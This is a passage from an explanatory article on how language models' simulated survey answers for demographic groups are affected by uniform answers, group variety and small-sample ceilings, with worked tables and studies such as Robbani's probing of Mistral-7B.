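A model that makes everyone sound warm will match whichever group really does express more engaging emotions, so the closer match with Latin Americans does not show that the models understand them better. The researchers suggest that preference training may have encouraged this warmth. The models also matched Latin Americans better with English prompts than with Spanish ones, the opposite of what happened with Jordan. Prompting in the local language is therefore not a reliable way to bring out what a model has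 learned about a country.

### Errors that favour no fixed group

If a model gives nearly the same answer for everyone, it will seem to favour the group that happens to be closest to that answer. Suppose 50 per cent of group one, 65 per cent of group two and 80 per cent of group three would answer "yes" to a question. One model gives "yes" a probability of 50 per cent for every group, and another gives it 75 per cent. The table shows each model's error for each group in percentage points.

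| | Group one | Group two | Group three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that gives 50 per cent | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Model that gives 75 per cent | 25 | 10 | 5 |

The first model seems to favour group one and the second model seems to favour group three, although neither has learned anything about either group. The order could be different again on another question.

Boelaert and co-authors (2025) found this sort of pattern in several models and called it machine bias. The groups that a model represented best varied by model and topic, so the errors could not come simply from one group's views dominating the training text. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the results, which cover happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in five countries. Most of the error for a group depended on how far its answers were from the model's average answer. On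 happiness, the typical difference between two groups simulated by Mixtral was only 29 per cent of the real difference.

The researchers then tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and compared them with a baseline that ignored demographics and predicted the average of all groups' real answers for every group. The baseline's accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.92 out of 1, depending on the question, and it did at least as well as the models in 157 of 164 tests.

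The baseline had an advantage because it used the real average, which the models did not have. But it contained no information about differences between groups, so high accuracy for a group does not show that a model has learned what makes that group different.

da Silva and colleagues tested that separately by checking whether the pairs of groups that differed most in the survey also differed most in the simulation. The median correlation was only 0.06. Nor did larger differences between simulated groups solve the problem. In nine of 52 tests of models without extra cultural training, the simulated groups differed more than the real ones, but the correlation exceeded 0.1 in only one of the nine. These models changed their answers a lot from group to group, but mostly in the wrong places.

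Giving six models extra training on answers based on Mexican survey data didn't fix this either. On average, the models' overall answers for Mexico moved closer to the real Mexican average, but they didn't get better at simulating differences within Mexico.

### How a group's variety affects its score

Some apparent differences in accuracy come from how much a group's members agree with one another. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions covered facts such as sex, health insurance and employment.

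The models' answers depended heavily on the labels, and many models favoured whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the options and averaged the results to remove this bias, the answers came close to an even split, whatever the question. Nearly half of Americans are men and only a small share gave birth in the past year, but the models' answers barely reflected such differences.

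A model that splits its answers evenly will most resemble the groups whose own answers are most evenly split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained which demographic groups models seemed to represent best, both in the census data and in surveys from earlier studies. They did not need to consider how much text each group had written to explain the pattern.

Their study is limited as evidence about simulation because the prompts did not ask the models to answer as members of a group, and most of the models are now old. Among models with more than 70 billion parameters, post-training brought the answers closer to the census figures. But the same problem can affect newer models, and it can run in the opposite direction when a model concentrates its answers too much.

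Two hypothetical groups answering the four-option question illustrate why. The varied group splits 55/20/15/10, and the agreed group splits 85/8/5/2. The table compares two models that have learned nothing about either group.

| | Match rate, varied group | Match rate, agreed group | Distance, varied group | Distance, agreed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
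| Always A | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Distance here means total variation distance, so lower is better. The model that splits evenly appears to represent the varied group twice as well. The model that always answers A appears to favour the agreed group on both measures.

This could explain some of the *SocioBench* results. Its scores are match rates, and most of the models concentrated their answers more than people did, so groups whose members gave similar answers would have had an advantage. Women might have scored higher on citizenship only because their answers were slightly more alike than men's. Researchers can check this by comparing each group's score with the share of its members who chose the most common answer.

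In one of the clearest examples from the comparison of countries, more than 95 per cent of Iraqis said they trusted their family completely, compared with about 60 per cent of Americans. GLM-4-9B gave this answer a probability of about 40 per cent for both. Jian and colleagues interpret this as the model pulling Iraqis toward American views, but a model that spread its answers too widely for everyone would produce the same result. The model's 40 per cent is lower than both real figures, and it is closer to the American one only because Americans are more divided.

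On more than half of the survey's questions, the model's answers for Iraqis were closer to real Americans' answers than to real Iraqis'. The same objection applies wherever Iraqis agree with one another more than Americans do. It does not apply to the Jordanian example, because a model that spread its answers too widely would not have chosen freedom every time. So some of the bias toward American views is probably real, but the total is hard to estimate.

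The researchers tested whether variety within a country affected accuracy and found no consistent effect. Across the nine models, the median correlation between a country's variety and its accuracy was 0.13. However, they measured variety by how much a country's subgroups, such as younger and older women, differed from one another. If every subgroup were evenly split on every question, the country would score zero, even though its people would be deeply divided. The test therefore doesn't rule out the problem that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

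### Reading accuracy against its ceiling

A group's match rate can be no higher than the share of the group that chose its most common answer. Comparing each match rate with this maximum makes it easier to compare groups whose answers vary by different amounts. It can also reverse a conclusion, as it does for the abortion question in the study by Li and colleagues.

| | Every subgroup counts equally | Larger subgroups count for more |
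|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's match rate | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Ceiling | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Share of the ceiling reached | 71% | 88% |

GPT-4 seems to do better on large subgroups when its match rate is compared with the highest possible rate, which fits the view that dominant groups have an advantage. The match rate alone would suggest that it does better on small subgroups, since the rate falls when larger ones are given more weight, but the highest possible rate falls further.

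The second conclusion is also doubtful, because very small subgroups inflate the ceiling. Suppose the researchers drew every subgroup at random from a population that splits 55/20/15/10 across four answers. The best possible model always gives the population's most common answer and matches 55 per cent of people. In a subgroup of one, that person's answer is always the subgroup's most common answer, so the ceiling is 100 per cent and the model seems to reach only 55 per cent of it. In subgroups of two, the average ceiling is 69 per cent and the model seems to reach 80 per cent of it. The model seems to reach the full ceiling only in large subgroups.

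Some of the gap between 71 and 88 per cent is therefore an effect of sample size, and small subgroups might have no real disadvantage. A fairer test would find the most common answer among half of a subgroup's members and use the other half to calculate the ceiling. Many of the 395 subgroups in this study had too few respondents for this.

### What a model knows about a group but does not use

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested whether a model that has learned a group's views will simulate that group accurately. The study used the base model Mistral-7B and poll answers from 169 American groups, each defined by two traits, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29.

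Robbani first looked inside the model for knowledge of the groups. A neural network turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, which researchers can read at many points in the network. At each point, Robbani measured how far apart these numbers were for every pair of groups, then compared the distances with how differently the two groups had answered the polls. At the best points, the correlation was about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for those defined by race and religion. These estimates account for the luck involved in picking the best of more than a thousand points.

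The model had therefore learned some real differences between groups, some kinds better than others. This partly supports the idea that models learn about groups unevenly, but the comparison is between types of trait, so it doesn't show that the model had learned more about dominant groups.

The model's answers barely reflected this knowledge. When Robbani replaced the whole demographic identity in the prompt, the model's predictions moved only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, which is less than 2 per cent of the total error of about 0.37. In one example, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but changing the persona moved the prediction by only 1.7 points. Replacing the identity had a somewhat larger effect in a post-trained version of Mistral-7B, at 3.9 per cent of the error.

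These percentages may not apply to larger or newer models. GPT-3.5, for example, responded to the persona enough to exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans. But for a model that responds to personas as little as Mistral-7B does, comparing accuracy between groups mostly measures how close each group already was to the model's usual answer.

Robbani also tried to recover the missing knowledge by training a simple statistical method to predict a group's answers from the numbers inside the model. For groups defined by age and party, this reduced the average error from 0.300 to 0.211. Averaging other groups' real answers to the same question gave an error of 0.133, without using any information about the group. A researcher who already has those answers could therefore estimate a missing group's answers more accurately from their average than from anything this model produced.
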